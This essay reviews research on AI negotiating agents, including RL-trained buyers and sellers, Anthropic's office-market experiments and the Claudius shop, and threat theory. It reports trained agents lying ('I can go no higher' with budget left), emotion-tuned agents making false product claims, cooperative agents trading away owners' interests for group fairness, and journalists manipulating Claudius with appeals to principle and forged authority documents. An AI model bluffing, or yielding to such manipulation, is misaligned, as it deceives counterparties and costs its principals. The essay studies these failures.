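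Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in completed deals, and reinforcement learning undid the gain. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B model's share as a buyer rose from 22 to 41 percent and then fell to 20 percent. Imitation also made most of the models more likely to walk away. As a seller, the 14B model closed 97 percent of the possible deals before training, 49 percent after imitation and 99 percent after reinforcement learning. Its final share was 40 percent, almost the same as before training. The pattern was similar against o3-mini, which the models had not trained against.

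The researchers blame the reward, which was the sum of four parts:

R = 0.5 × valid format + 0.5 × working commands + 0.5 × consistency + share of surplus

Each part of the reward ranged from 0 to 1. The last part was 0 both when the model walked away and when it accepted a deal that lost money. Suppose a seller with a reservation price of $50 receives an offer of $45. Accepting loses $5 and refusing loses nothing, but this part of the reward is 0 either way. It therefore gives the model no incentive to learn when to walk away, since only closing a deal can earn points.

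This explains the loss-making deals well. When no profitable deal was possible, the 8B model sold at a loss to GPT-4.1 in 4 percent of cases before training, 0.5 percent after imitation and 4 percent again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, the rate after reinforcement learning was 6.5 percent. The 14B model almost never made this mistake at any stage.

The explanation works less well for the fall in surplus, because the reward was higher for better deals. For the 14B seller, closing more deals made sense. Even with a 68 percent share, the highest that imitation produced for sellers in any price bracket, closing 49 percent of deals would have earned it only about 34 percent of the available surplus, compared with 38 percent before training. But the 8B buyer earned about 28 percent after imitation, from a 41 percent share of 70 percent of the deals. With its final share of 20 percent,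 it would have earned less than that even if it had closed every deal. Reinforcement learning therefore made this model worse at earning surplus, which the last part of the reward measured.

The consistency score may have contributed. It penalised a model for accepting a worse offer than one it had already refused, and for proposing terms worse than those the other side had already turned down. A model that accepts the first offer can't make either mistake. In addition, the surplus was worth 1 point and the rest of the reward up to 1.5, so a model could score well while bargaining badly.

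### A buyer that learned to push

Reinforcement learning had a very different effect in Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to buy Amazon products from an untrained copy of itself, without an imitation stage. The buyer could send up to six messages. If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price, the reward for a deal was:

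R = (B − P) / |B − C|

Walking away earned 0. Proposing a price over budget, or breaking the format rules, earned −1 and ended the talks. This reward therefore distinguishes a sensible refusal from a bad deal, unlike the one in the previous experiment. The software stopped the seller from going below its cost, so the buyer couldn't profit from that mistake.

The buyer went through four phases in 60 rounds of training, each with 512 negotiations:

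- In rounds 0 to 12, it learned to open far below its budget, where it had previously opened close to it.
- In rounds 12 to 20, its openings were so low that sellers often refused to deal, and talks dragged on.
- In rounds 20 to 30, it raised its openings slightly and reached more deals.
- In rounds 30 to 60, it lowered its openings again, but this time it still reached a deal about 90 percent of the time.

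On 128 products not used in training, the trained buyer got 84 percent of the surplus in completed deals, compared with 24 percent for the untrained model and 44 percent for GPT-5.4 set to reason at length. The next table compares the trained buyer and GPT-5.4 as buyers against different sellers. One seller is also GPT-5.4, and the rest are the untrained Qwen3 model, sometimes with instructions to behave in a particular way. Rewards are averages over all talks, including those that failed.

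| Seller | Trained buyer's reward | Trained buyer's deals | GPT-5.4's reward | GPT-5.4's deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.77 | 92% | 0.40 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 75% | 0.18 | 91% |
| Begging | 0.70 | 77% | 0.38 | 89% |
| Insulting | 0.50 | 73% | 0.23 | 64% |
| Unyielding | 0.12 | 40% | 0.03 | 7% |

Two sets of these figures are uncertain. Liu and colleagues elsewhere give GPT-5.4 lower rewards against the insulting and unyielding sellers, 0.13 and roughly zero. They also report 0.41 as both the trained buyer's reward against the GPT-5.4 seller and its average share in completed deals, but the two can't be equal if a quarter of the talks failed. If the share is correct, the reward was about 0.31. The trained buyer stays ahead whichever figures are correct.

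The researchers suggest that general-purpose models do badly against begging sellers because they show "artificial empathy". The table barely supports this explanation. GPT-5.4 earned almost as much from begging sellers as from ordinary ones, and it was far behind the trained buyer even with ordinary sellers.

#### Persuasion or price?

Liu and colleagues call the last phase "advanced persuasion", but they didn't test whether the buyer's words made any difference. The buyer may have learned only which sequence of prices a Qwen3 seller will accept. They could have tested this by letting the two sides exchange only numbers, as Shah and colleagues did in the house sale.

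In one published negotiation, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 for a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. It opened at $10, saying its budget was tight, and then offered $25, which it called fair. When the seller asked for $35, the buyer offered $30 and wrote, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. The untrained model, given the same product, opened at $50, revealed its full budget in its next message and paid all of it.

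At $25, the buyer would have received about 95 percent of the surplus. It couldn't have known this, because the seller's cost was hidden. But in its private reasoning, the buyer described the offer as a way to test the seller's flexibility and didn't consider whether the price was fair. Its claim that it could go no higher was false, since it had $26 left.

Training may not have taught the buyer all of these lines. The instructions included a sample message from a buyer on a tight budget who asks to pay $10, and the trained buyer's opening nearly copies it. The buyer may have taken the line from the prompt and learned in training when using it raises its payoff.

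Negotiating agents also learned to deceive before current language models existed. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents on 5,808 negotiations between people and then used reinforcement learning to improve the agents' results. The agents sometimes pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so they could later concede it. People use this trick too, so the agents may have picked it up from the human negotiations.

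#### Why did the two experiments differ?

| | Bergemann and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Qwen3 8B and 14B | Qwen3 30B |
| Role | Buyer or seller | Buyer |
| Opponent in training | GPT-4.1 | Untrained copy of the same model |
| Reward for a loss-making deal | Same as for walking away | Negative |
| Separate points for format and consistency | Up to 1.5 | None |
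| Penalty for moving away from the starting model | Yes | No |
| Share of surplus after reinforcement learning | Close to the untrained level | More than three times the untrained level |

The most obvious difference is the treatment of loss-making deals, but any of the others could also have mattered, since nobody has varied them one at a time. Knowing that an agent was trained for payoff is still not enough to predict how it will bargain. One version of this training produced a buyer that held out for most of the surplus, while the other produced models that settled for about as little as they had before.

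### One seller, several buyers

Much the same team then trained a Qwen3 30B model as a seller (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*). The seller has one product and three possible buyers, who can't see each other's conversations. It can send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer, so it has to choose whom to pursue. The buyers are copies of a buyer from the earlier experiment, which had learned to bargain hard. The reward is the seller's profit as a share of the gap between its cost and the list price, with −1 for selling below cost or breaking the rules.

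The seller first learned not to sell at a loss. Its rate of below-cost offers fell from about 25 percent to 0.5 percent in the first 12 training steps. It then closed more deals up to step 30, but at prices barely above cost. After that, it started to hold out for higher prices, and by step 72 it was getting about 68 percent of the possible profit on each deal.

In the final test, the trained seller closed 82.8 percent of its negotiations and got 70 percent of the possible profit on those deals. GPT-5.1, set to reason at length, closed 68 percent and got 18 percent of the possible profit. The trained seller made 99.5 percent of its deals with the buyer who had the largest budget, compared with 38 percent for GPT-5.1.

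The researchers attribute this to careful probing of the buyers' budgets, but a simpler strategy could achieve much the same. In every market, one buyer could pay the full list price and the others could pay at most 80 percent of it, so a seller that refuses to go much below the list price will end up with the richest buyer without identifying that buyer first.

This seller bluffed too. In one negotiation over a product that cost it $18.75, it told one buyer that it couldn't accept less than the list price of $34.99, and told another, "I cannot go below $34.99." Three turns later, it accepted $32.50 from the first buyer.

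Liu and colleagues also tested the seller in larger markets, with five buyers, nine messages and a wider mix of budgets. Its share of the possible profit rose to 77 percent, but it closed only 71 percent of its negotiations. GPT-5.1 closed 95 percent, with a profit share of 42 percent. The trained seller still had the higher average reward, 0.54 compared with 0.40.

The researchers see the trained seller's missed deals as a deliberate choice of profit over volume, but they could also be a habit from training, where some buyer could always afford the list price. In the new test, each buyer's budget was equally likely to fall anywhere between 40 and 115 percent of the list price, which gave each buyer an 80 percent chance of being unable to afford it. With five buyers, nobody could afford the list price in about a third of the markets. A seller that kept holding out for that price would lose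 deals it could have made at a profit.

### Preference, tactic or habit?

An agent may refuse an offer out of a preference for fairness, as a tactic for getting a better offer, or from a habit formed when refusing was rewarded. Once refusing no longer brings any benefit, an agent with a preference keeps refusing, an agent using a tactic stops at once, and an agent with a habit stops only after more training. A one-off ultimatum game would separate the tactic from the other two, but none of these researchers ran one with a language model they had trained.

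A buyer trained for payoff can still refuse profitable offers. The trained buyer turned down $35 for the cologne, which would have saved it $21, because it could still get a better price. This looks like a tactic, but the same buyer might turn down an offer of 20 percent of the money in a one-off game, because refusing early prices had raised its payoff in training. An observer could easily mistake that for a human dislike of unfairness. The 8B model that Bergemann and colleagues trained might instead accept almost anything, since it sometimes accepted deals that lost money.

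There is little sign that generosity survives training for payoff. The trained buyer kept 84 percent of the surplus in its deals, and its reward gave it no reason to leave more for the seller. But because it couldn't see the seller's cost, even a buyer that cared about equality might have taken more than half by accident. A dictator game, or a negotiation in which both sides know the surplus, would show whether the buyer had any generosity left.

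The language of fairness survived training, at least in the published example, where the buyer called its price fair to get it accepted. Bluffing survived too. None of the rewards for the Qwen3 models penalized false statements more than true ones, so training did not discourage bluffs that worked. Bluffing might lose an agent money in later deals if customers could look up its past claims, but customers in these experiments had no such record.

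## Which AI negotiators are exploited, and how?

An agent can do badly for its principal in two ways. It can accept a deal that is worse than no deal, or a profitable deal that is worse than an equally placed agent would have got. In the earlier bicycle example, the seller's reservation price is $60 and the buyer's is $100. An agent that sells the bicycle for $55 loses its principal $5. An agent that sells it for $65 gains $5, but if other agents in the same position usually get $80, it has let the buyer keep $15 more than usual.

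Both kinds count as exploitation, even if the other side never meant to take advantage. The first is easy to detect because the principal can compare the price with their own reservation price. Detecting the second requires repeating the negotiation with a different agent, which rarely happens outside an experiment.

### The same goods, a weaker agent

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let agents trade their belongings for a week in December 2025. In a short interview, each employee told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each also received $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and haggled on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

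The researchers ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. In the one all-Opus run that was real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants later met to hand over the goods.

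For the same item, an Opus seller earned $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The same person paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku sold it.

When Opus sold to Haiku, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. That $5.55 gap probably overstates what a weak buyer loses, because the two averages may cover different mixes of items. The $2.45 estimate avoids this problem, but Anthropic warns that it could also be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

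Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The averages were 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku, and Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't notice their disadvantage. The evidence supports this only weakly. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results. Statistical significance would have required at least 20, so a moderate preference could have gone undetected. But participants saw the results of all four runs before they answered, while a real customer would see only one and have even less chance of noticing.

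Some participants asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, while others wanted them to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher, and the effect mostly vanished once Anthropic accounted for this. Aggressive buyers paid no less. Since participants chose their own instructions, this wasn't a randomised test.

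In a sequel, *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic varied the instructions itself. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent an agent to trade it for one they would enjoy. The researchers then re-ran every market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. However, agents told to be tough and merciless did slightly better than others, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Some cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that every agent could bring one home.

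Those owners got less than they might have, though nobody had outwitted their agents. People swapping books with colleagues may well approve of that, but a company buying steel wouldn't. An agent that makes concessions for the good of the group is spending its owner's money on its own idea of fairness, much like the models that made hyper-fair offers in the ultimatum game.

### Worse than walking away

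*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often agents accept a deal that loses money, which neither of the experiments above shows. This is a different team from the one that had MBA students bargain with GPT-5. They simulated sales of cars, electronics and property, with nine models playing both buyer and seller. Both sides knew the list price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20 percent below that cost to 20 percent above the list price, so in some cases the only sensible outcome was no deal.

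Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in 12 percent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6 percent, while the other seven models did so in 0.4 to 5 percent. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on a $1,000 iPhone but whose agent agreed to pay $900. Models overspent only when their budget was below the list price. Selling agents were most likely to sell below cost when the buyer had a very low budget.

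Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that less capable models were much more likely to accept contracts that lost money for one side. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 negotiations in which a supplier and a buyer with private information about demand had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The weakest tier of models accepted such contracts in 19.2 percent of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6 percent, and the strongest tier in none.

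Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, still sometimes tried to accept offers that would have left it worse off than no deal in Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), *Who Should Know What?*. Copies of each of ten recent models bargained over the price of a single item. Sonnet 5 made this mistake 13 times across 270 negotiations, and the software blocked it each time. In one case, a buyer to whom the item was worth $41.40 tried to accept a price of $55. In its private explanation, the buyer calculated that it would lose $13.60 and ended with "reject instead".

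In 11 of the 13 cases, the model wrote that it should refuse but accepted anyway, so it had usually done the arithmetic correctly. Erdogan and colleagues had set every model to low reasoning effort, which may have contributed. A firm that checked only its agent's reasoning would have missed the error, but a program that compares the agreed price with the principal's limit would catch it every time.

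### How much does a weak agent lose?

Zhu and colleagues also estimated the second kind of loss. They treated DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5 and two Qwen2.5 models as the weak ones, and compared 39 sales that every pairing completed. Weak buyers paid a strong seller 1 to 2 percent more than a strong buyer did, and weak sellers received 7 to 14 percent less from a strong buyer than a strong seller did.

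The 2 percent looks small because it is a share of the whole price. When DeepSeek-R1 was both buyer and seller, the discount averaged 6.1 percent off the list price. GPT-3.5 got 3.0 percent from the same seller, about half as much. The sellers' losses are also larger than they look, because the figures that Zhu and colleagues and Stanford HAI describe as lost profit compare the prices paid. If a product costs the seller $80 and the price falls 14 percent, from $100 to $86, the profit falls 70 percent, from $20 to $6.

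The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's did. The average discount varied by 14.9 percentage points across selling models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buying models when GPT-3.5 was the seller. GPT-3.5 completed more sales than most of the other models but earned the least in total, so a high rate of agreement can be a sign of exploitation. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the gaps between current ones may be quite different.

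Liang and Xu tested newer models and found that being stronger doesn't guarantee a model a good share. Among OpenAI's models, strength helped a little: a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 percent of the surplus from a GPT-5.2 seller, while the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2 percent. Across companies, stronger models didn't reliably get more. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model accepted no loss-making contracts, but as a seller it kept only 27 percent of the surplus against other companies' strongest models, the lowest share of the three. When two copies of the same Qwen model bargained, the buyer got 70 percent on average, compared with 40 percent for OpenAI's models and 50 percent for Google's.

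A better model reliably prevents deals that lose money, but a firm can buy one of the best available and still get a poor bargainer. Anthropic compared only its own models, which may be why model strength looked so decisive in its results.

Instructions mattered far more in the supply-chain negotiations than in Anthropic's office. Liang and Xu told the agents how much each side's gains would shrink with every round of delay, and these figures accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the split that the design could explain. Bargaining theory predicts an effect of this kind. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two sides take turns making offers, and the side that goes first gets this share of the surplus:

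share = (1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Here p and q are the discount factors of the first and second side, and a higher value means more patience. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, the first side gets 71 percent. If the values are reversed, it gets 36 percent. The supply-chain game is more complicated because the buyer has private information, but patience also helps there.

Unlike an instruction to be tough, which changes an agent's manner, telling both sides that the agent can wait for a deal changes its bargaining position. Liang and Xu suggest that a firm could gain by making its agent more patient than the firm itself is. But their agents treated the announced patience figures as facts, which an opponent in a real negotiation would have no reason to do.

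### What the agents know

An agent may also lose because it lacks information, a problem that a more skilful model can only partly fix. In Project Swap, Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what agents didn't know about their owners, not to how they traded. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 percent of pairs, where guessing would average 50 percent. Even an agent that bargained perfectly could therefore get its owner the wrong book. In Project Deal, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

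Agents also reveal too much to the other side. In the consumer sales, several of the weaker models paid more than the list price when the buyer had a high budget. In the conversations Zhu and colleagues examined, this often happened after the seller asked about the buyer's budget, the buyer revealed it despite instructions to avoid doing so, and the seller then asked for a price near that figure. A buyer who can get the same product elsewhere at the list price would be better off with no deal.

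Even buyers who stayed below the list price bargained less when they had more to spend. Their average discount differed by nearly 9 percentage points between the budgets where they did best and worst. The agents seem to have treated the budget as a target and stopped bargaining once the price fell below it. An owner who sets a generous limit just to be safe may therefore pay more.

Erdogan and colleagues varied what each side knew about the other. In their bargaining game, the seller's cost and the buyer's value both lay between $20 and $100. In one condition the agents learned only that a profitable price existed, and in another they learned both figures exactly. They exchanged two, four or six messages, and the last message could only accept or reject. The table shows the seller's average share of the surplus in completed deals.

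| Model and number of messages | What both sides knew | Seller's share when the seller started | Seller's share when the buyer started |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, two | That a deal was possible | 69% | 27% |
| GPT-5.1, two | Exact cost and value | 97% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1, six | Exact cost and value | 75% | 33% |
| Grok 4.7, six | Exact cost and value | 99% | 17% |

With two messages and exact figures, the negotiation is effectively an ultimatum game. The GPT-5.1 responders that accepted got 3 percent of the surplus or less on average, a share that most students would refuse. These averages exclude failed talks, so they don't show how often GPT-5.1 refused. With exact figures and six messages, Grok 4.7 reached a deal in all 30 negotiations, including those in which the buyer kept about 1 percent.

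The advantage of starting comes mostly from the rules. The number of messages is even, so the side that starts can also make the last offer. With exact figures, GPT-5.1 used that last offer in 17 of 30 six-message negotiations, and in 13 of those it asked for more than before.

Other models did not press this advantage when they had time to talk. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal as 4s(1 − s), where s is one side's share, so an equal split scores 1 and a deal that gives one side everything scores 0. With exact figures and two messages, deals between copies of GPT-6 Sol scored 0.06 on average and deals between copies of Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.24, so the side with less got on average at most 3 and 12 percent, respectively. With six messages, the average scores rose to 0.83 and 0.92, so that side got on average at least 29 and 36 percent, even though the side that started could still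 have waited and made a greedy final offer. So the same model can look ruthless or fair depending on the number of messages.

Information was of little use to a side that couldn't make the offer. When only the seller knew both figures and the buyer made the single offer, sellers in nine of the ten models did no better, and sometimes worse, than when both sides knew only that a deal was possible. The same knowledge helped sellers in all ten models when they made the offer.

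In another game, the agents swapped two kinds of goods, and better trades could increase the total gain. Exact information helped some models and hurt others. When copies of Claude Sonnet 5 knew each other's exact values, rather than only which good the other preferred, they went from 72 to 86 percent of the greatest possible gain, and both sides benefited. With the same information, copies of GPT-6 Sol fell from 98 to 91 percent. In the markets that gave the second agent more scope to take advantage of the first, the second agent's gain rose by 11 points and the first agent's fell by 22.5. GPT-6 Sol already knew enough to find good trades, so the extra detail mainly helped one copy take more from the other.

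### Talked out of the stock

A Claude agent called Claudius lost money running an office shop, for reasons that skill and information don't explain. At Anthropic's offices, employees goaded an early version into selling goods at a substantial loss. The company later moved the experiment to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that nearly 70 journalists dealt with the agent there and twice got it to cut every price to zero. It also approved purchases of a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. It ended more than $1,000 in the red.

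Customers twice got Claudius to charge nothing, a price that is below cost without any need for calculation. They did this without out-calculating it or discovering its reservation price. On one occasion they persuaded it that charging money was against its principles, which looks like the kind of agreeableness that alignment training rewards. On the other they showed it forged documents about who was in charge. That failure is closer to a lack of information, because Claudius had no reliable way to check the documents, although a suspicious human shopkeeper would at least have called someone to ask about them.

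The shop is a single case, and its customers were journalists trying to break it. We have no comparison with the same model before alignment training, or with a human shopkeeper facing the same 70 people. Experiments between agents also don't settle whether agreeable conversation makes models give in. If it does, removing the conversation should help whichever side was losing. When Liang and Xu let agents exchange only numbers, the buyer's share between two copies of GPT-5-mini rose from 42 to 51 percent, as this explanation predicts. But the splits for two of Google's models, which had been close to even, shifted towards the seller.

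The three causes require different tests. If skill is the problem, a better model with the same instructions and information should do better, as Opus did. If information is the problem, the same model should improve once it has the missing facts. If agreeableness is the problem, the model should do worse against an opponent who pleads, flatters or argues than against one who only makes the same offers. Nobody has run all three tests on one agent, so the share of losses due to agreeableness is unknown. The evidence for the popular idea that models lose because they are too nice is mostly anecdotes like the shop.

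### Would refusing unfair offers have helped?

Refusing low offers protects people when others expect them to refuse. But for much of what went wrong in these experiments, that habit would have been unnecessary or would not have helped.

An agent doesn't need a sense of fairness to avoid deals that lose money. It can refuse to pay $55 for something worth $41.40 if it has a price limit that its own reasoning can't override. The same kind of limit would have saved much of Claudius's stock. A fairness norm might even have made the shop do worse, since the journalists won one of their two price cuts by appealing to the agent's idea of what was right.

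In Anthropic's market, refusing a low offer would mostly have come too late to prevent the loss. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid against each other. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same stone and sold it for $35. Haiku lost most of the money by setting a low asking price. The $35 offer was close to that price, so it wasn't insulting, and Haiku couldn't see how much more the buyer would have paid.

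An agent can hold out for a better price without knowing the surplus, but then it is following a pricing strategy, not a fairness norm. Suppose a seller has a reservation price of $10 and its buyers have limits spread evenly between $10 and $30. If the seller insists on $20, half the buyers agree and it gains $5 on average. If it settles for $12, nine in ten agree and it gains $1.80 on average. The seller does better by refusing $12, even if $12 would be a fair price for some of those buyers.

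Refusing low offers as humans do would have helped most where both sides knew the surplus. If the surplus is $40, a Grok 4.7 buyer that accepts 1.3 percent of it gains 52 cents. By refusing, the buyer would lose those 52 cents, but the seller would lose $39.48. A seller that knew the buyer would refuse anything below a quarter of the surplus would do better to offer $10. In a trade between two copies of GPT-5.1, one agent described a counteroffer that raised its own share from 27 to 93 percent as "more balanced." The other objected, and they settled on a more equal deal.

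But if both sides hold out without agreeing on what is fair, they may end up with nothing. Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price without seeing the others. When everyone knew everyone's exact values and costs, sellers in all ten models asked for more and buyers in nine offered less, so many profitable trades failed. The total gain fell from 95 to 64 percent of the maximum for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 97 to 62 percent for Grok 4.7. With one buyer and one seller, a shared norm of equal division would prevent this, because both would name the price halfway between the seller's cost and the buyer's value. An agent that has learned to refuse still lacks part of the human norm if it doesn't know which split the other side also considers fair.

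## Will AI negotiators make threats and carry them out?

A responder who refuses an unfair offer is carrying out a threat. Turning down $2 out of $10 loses the responder $2 and the proposer $8, and this improves offers only if proposers expect it. If an agent can commit to refusing unfair offers, that ability could also help it extort more than a fair share.

Unlike a responder who rejects an offer, a buyer who can get the same bicycle elsewhere for $90 loses nothing by refusing to pay $95, so the seller has good reason to believe her refusal, provided the other bicycle exists. If the seller threatens to spread rumours about the buyer unless she pays $95, she may end up worse off than if they had never met, whereas a responder's refusal only denies the proposer a gain. But spreading rumours takes effort and may bring the seller trouble, so he, like the responder, has to convince the other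 side that he would carry out the threat.

### Commitment and breakdown

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the best way to make someone believe a threat is to make it true. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, so he won't do it. A seller who knows this, and would rather sell at $16,000 than not at all, has to accept that price, so the buyer gains by limiting his own choices.

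The trick can fail if the seller doesn't know about the bet, or pays the third party a little to cancel it. It can also fail if the seller has made a similar commitment to accept no less than $19,000, in which case there is no sale. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, each of whom signs a binding final offer before the other's arrives.

John Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) deals with threats of harm. Each side first chooses what it will do if the talks fail, and is then bound to do it. The two sides then make their demands. If they are dividing a sum of money S, and the threats would leave them with d₁ and d₂, the first side gets:

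share = (S + d₁ − d₂) / 2

Suppose two firms can earn $100 together and nothing apart, so each gets $50. If the first firm can threaten a lawsuit that would cost it $10 and the other firm $50, its share rises to (100 − 10 + 50)/2 = $70. A threat therefore helps when it would hurt the other firm more than the firm making the threat. In Nash's solution neither firm sues, because both can foresee the result and agree.

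Real talks break down, and Vincent Crawford's *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982) explains how this can happen even when both sides are sensible. They decide whether to attempt a commitment before they know how hard it will be to back down, so they can't be sure it will hold. In a simplified version with invented numbers, two sides are dividing $100, and each can try to commit to taking $80. Each attempt has a 50% chance of holding. If only one side's commitment holds, the other side gets $20. If neither holds, they split the money equally, and if both hold, they get nothing. The table shows what one side earns on average.

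| | Other side doesn't try | Other side tries |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try to commit | $50 | $35 |
| Tries to commit | $65 | $37.50 |

Each side does better by trying, whatever the other side does, so both try. A quarter of the talks then fail, and each side averages $37.50 instead of the $50 it could have had.

### When is a threat worth making?

An example from Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, shows how much depends on the target. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising about Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Suppose that his leaving is worth $300 to her, and that he yields with probability p. If she always carries out her threat when he refuses, her expected gain is:

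300p − 100(1 − p) = 400p − 100

The threat is worth making only if p is above 25 percent. If Alice knows that Bob never yields, p is zero and threatening him would lose her $100, so she leaves him alone.

Bob's policy is a gamble, though. Suppose leaving the market would cost him $400 and the advertisements would cost him $500. Without the policy, he gives in and loses $400 each time somebody threatens him, while with it he loses $500 each time somebody carries out a threat anyway. The policy saves him money if it deters more than a fifth of the threats he would otherwise face.

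Bluffs are harder to deter. If Alice never intends to buy the advertisements, she loses nothing if Bob refuses, so even a 1 percent chance that he will give in makes the threat worth sending. Bob can safely ignore bluffs only if he can tell them from real threats.

### What software changes

Schelling noted that a principal can gain by sending an agent whose instructions are visible and hard to change. Software fits this description well. A program that blocks any payment above $16,000 commits the buyer to that limit, as the bet does, but without a third party for the seller to bribe. The buyer can copy the program to a thousand agents and could in principle let sellers inspect it.

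Some people conclude that AI agents will make stronger threats than humans do. A person who has threatened something that would also hurt them may lose their nerve, but a program can carry out the threat anyway. Software can also send threats in bulk, so a bluff that rarely works may still be profitable. Robert Frank argued that visible anger makes human threats believable, but an agent wouldn't need to show anger if the other side could verify its code.

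The opposite argument is that threats will become rarer, because targets can use the same technology. If Bob's agent has a visible rule against yielding to threats, Alice's agent can read it and see that a threat would lose money. An agent that feels no anger also has no urge to punish Bob once punishment serves no purpose.

The second argument depends on more assumptions. Alice's agent has to check Bob's rule before committing itself and respond to what it finds. An agent that learned to make threats by bargaining with targets that yielded might keep threatening one that never yields. If both agents commit without seeing each other's code, they are in the position of Schelling's letter writers. Bob also needs a way to prove that the code he shows is the code he runs.

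It is harder to prove a commitment when the negotiator is a language model. Other parties can read its instructions, but the instructions don't guarantee its behaviour. A simple price limit enforced outside the model is a much more convincing commitment than an instruction in its prompt to stand firm.

Never yielding would also be a mistake in ordinary bargaining. A proposer that treated every likely refusal as extortion would offer $1 out of $10 and usually get nothing. The agent has to distinguish a responder who wants a reasonable share from one who is abusing a commitment, and the two sides may disagree about where that line is.

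### Pleading, insults and bluffs

In early experiments, researchers told models which tactics to use. For *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Bianchi, Chia and colleagues built a set of bargaining games called NegotiationArena and had GPT-4 play against copies of itself. In some games, they told the second player to fake desperation and beg, or to be cunning and insult its opponent. They ran 80 games for each pairing.

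Feigned desperation raised payoffs by as much as 20 percent. It resembles Schelling's idea of commitment because the agent claims it can't give more, though it isn't a threat. But the agent offered no proof, and its opponent made concessions anyway.

Insults were riskier. In a version of the ultimatum game with counteroffers, a second player that used insults got more than its opponent in 82 percent of the games that ended in an unequal deal, while an ordinary second player almost never got more than half. But the insulting player's average payoff was about $49 out of $100, much the same as without insults, because more of its games ended with no deal and no money for either player.

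Whether GPT-4 refused offers also depended on the form of the game. In the standard ultimatum game, it accepted almost any positive offer, and it sometimes named the game in its reasoning. Bianchi and colleagues added a turn, so that the first player made an offer, the second made a counteroffer, and the first could only accept or reject it. The final decision was the same as in the standard game, but GPT-4 rejected lower offers more often. A model that seems unable to threaten refusal in the standard game may therefore carry out that threat in a slightly different one.

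These models are several generations old, but later work found similar tactics. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) used the same kind of buying and selling game, with agents playing different characters. In one example, a seller pleaded that a lower price would make it default on its loans. The buyer considered pushing further but reasoned that the seller might walk away "out of desperation or dignity". It accepted a price of 50 when it could have paid 60.

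Agents can also find such tactics without instructions to use them. *EvoEmo* (2025) tuned the emotions that agents expressed in price negotiations to raise their payoffs. It reports that sellers came to warn buyers that the price would rise unless they committed within five rounds, and made false claims about a product's condition or the demand for it. The warning is a conditional threat, but it doesn't bind the seller, who can quietly drop it if the buyer holds out.

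*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training agents for bargaining payoff made them stronger bargainers but less honest. Training the buyer and seller together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller and left less total gain than before training. Crawford's theory predicts this kind of loss when both sides harden their positions, but less honest agents could also lose deals because they mislead each other.

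Models don't always bluff when bluffing would help them. In the supply-chain negotiations that Liang and Xu ran, a buyer that privately knew demand was high could gain by pretending to expect low demand. Such buyers did this only 14 percent of the time on average. They did it least when they were impatient, although in theory impatient buyers should bluff the most.

### Do models do what they threaten?

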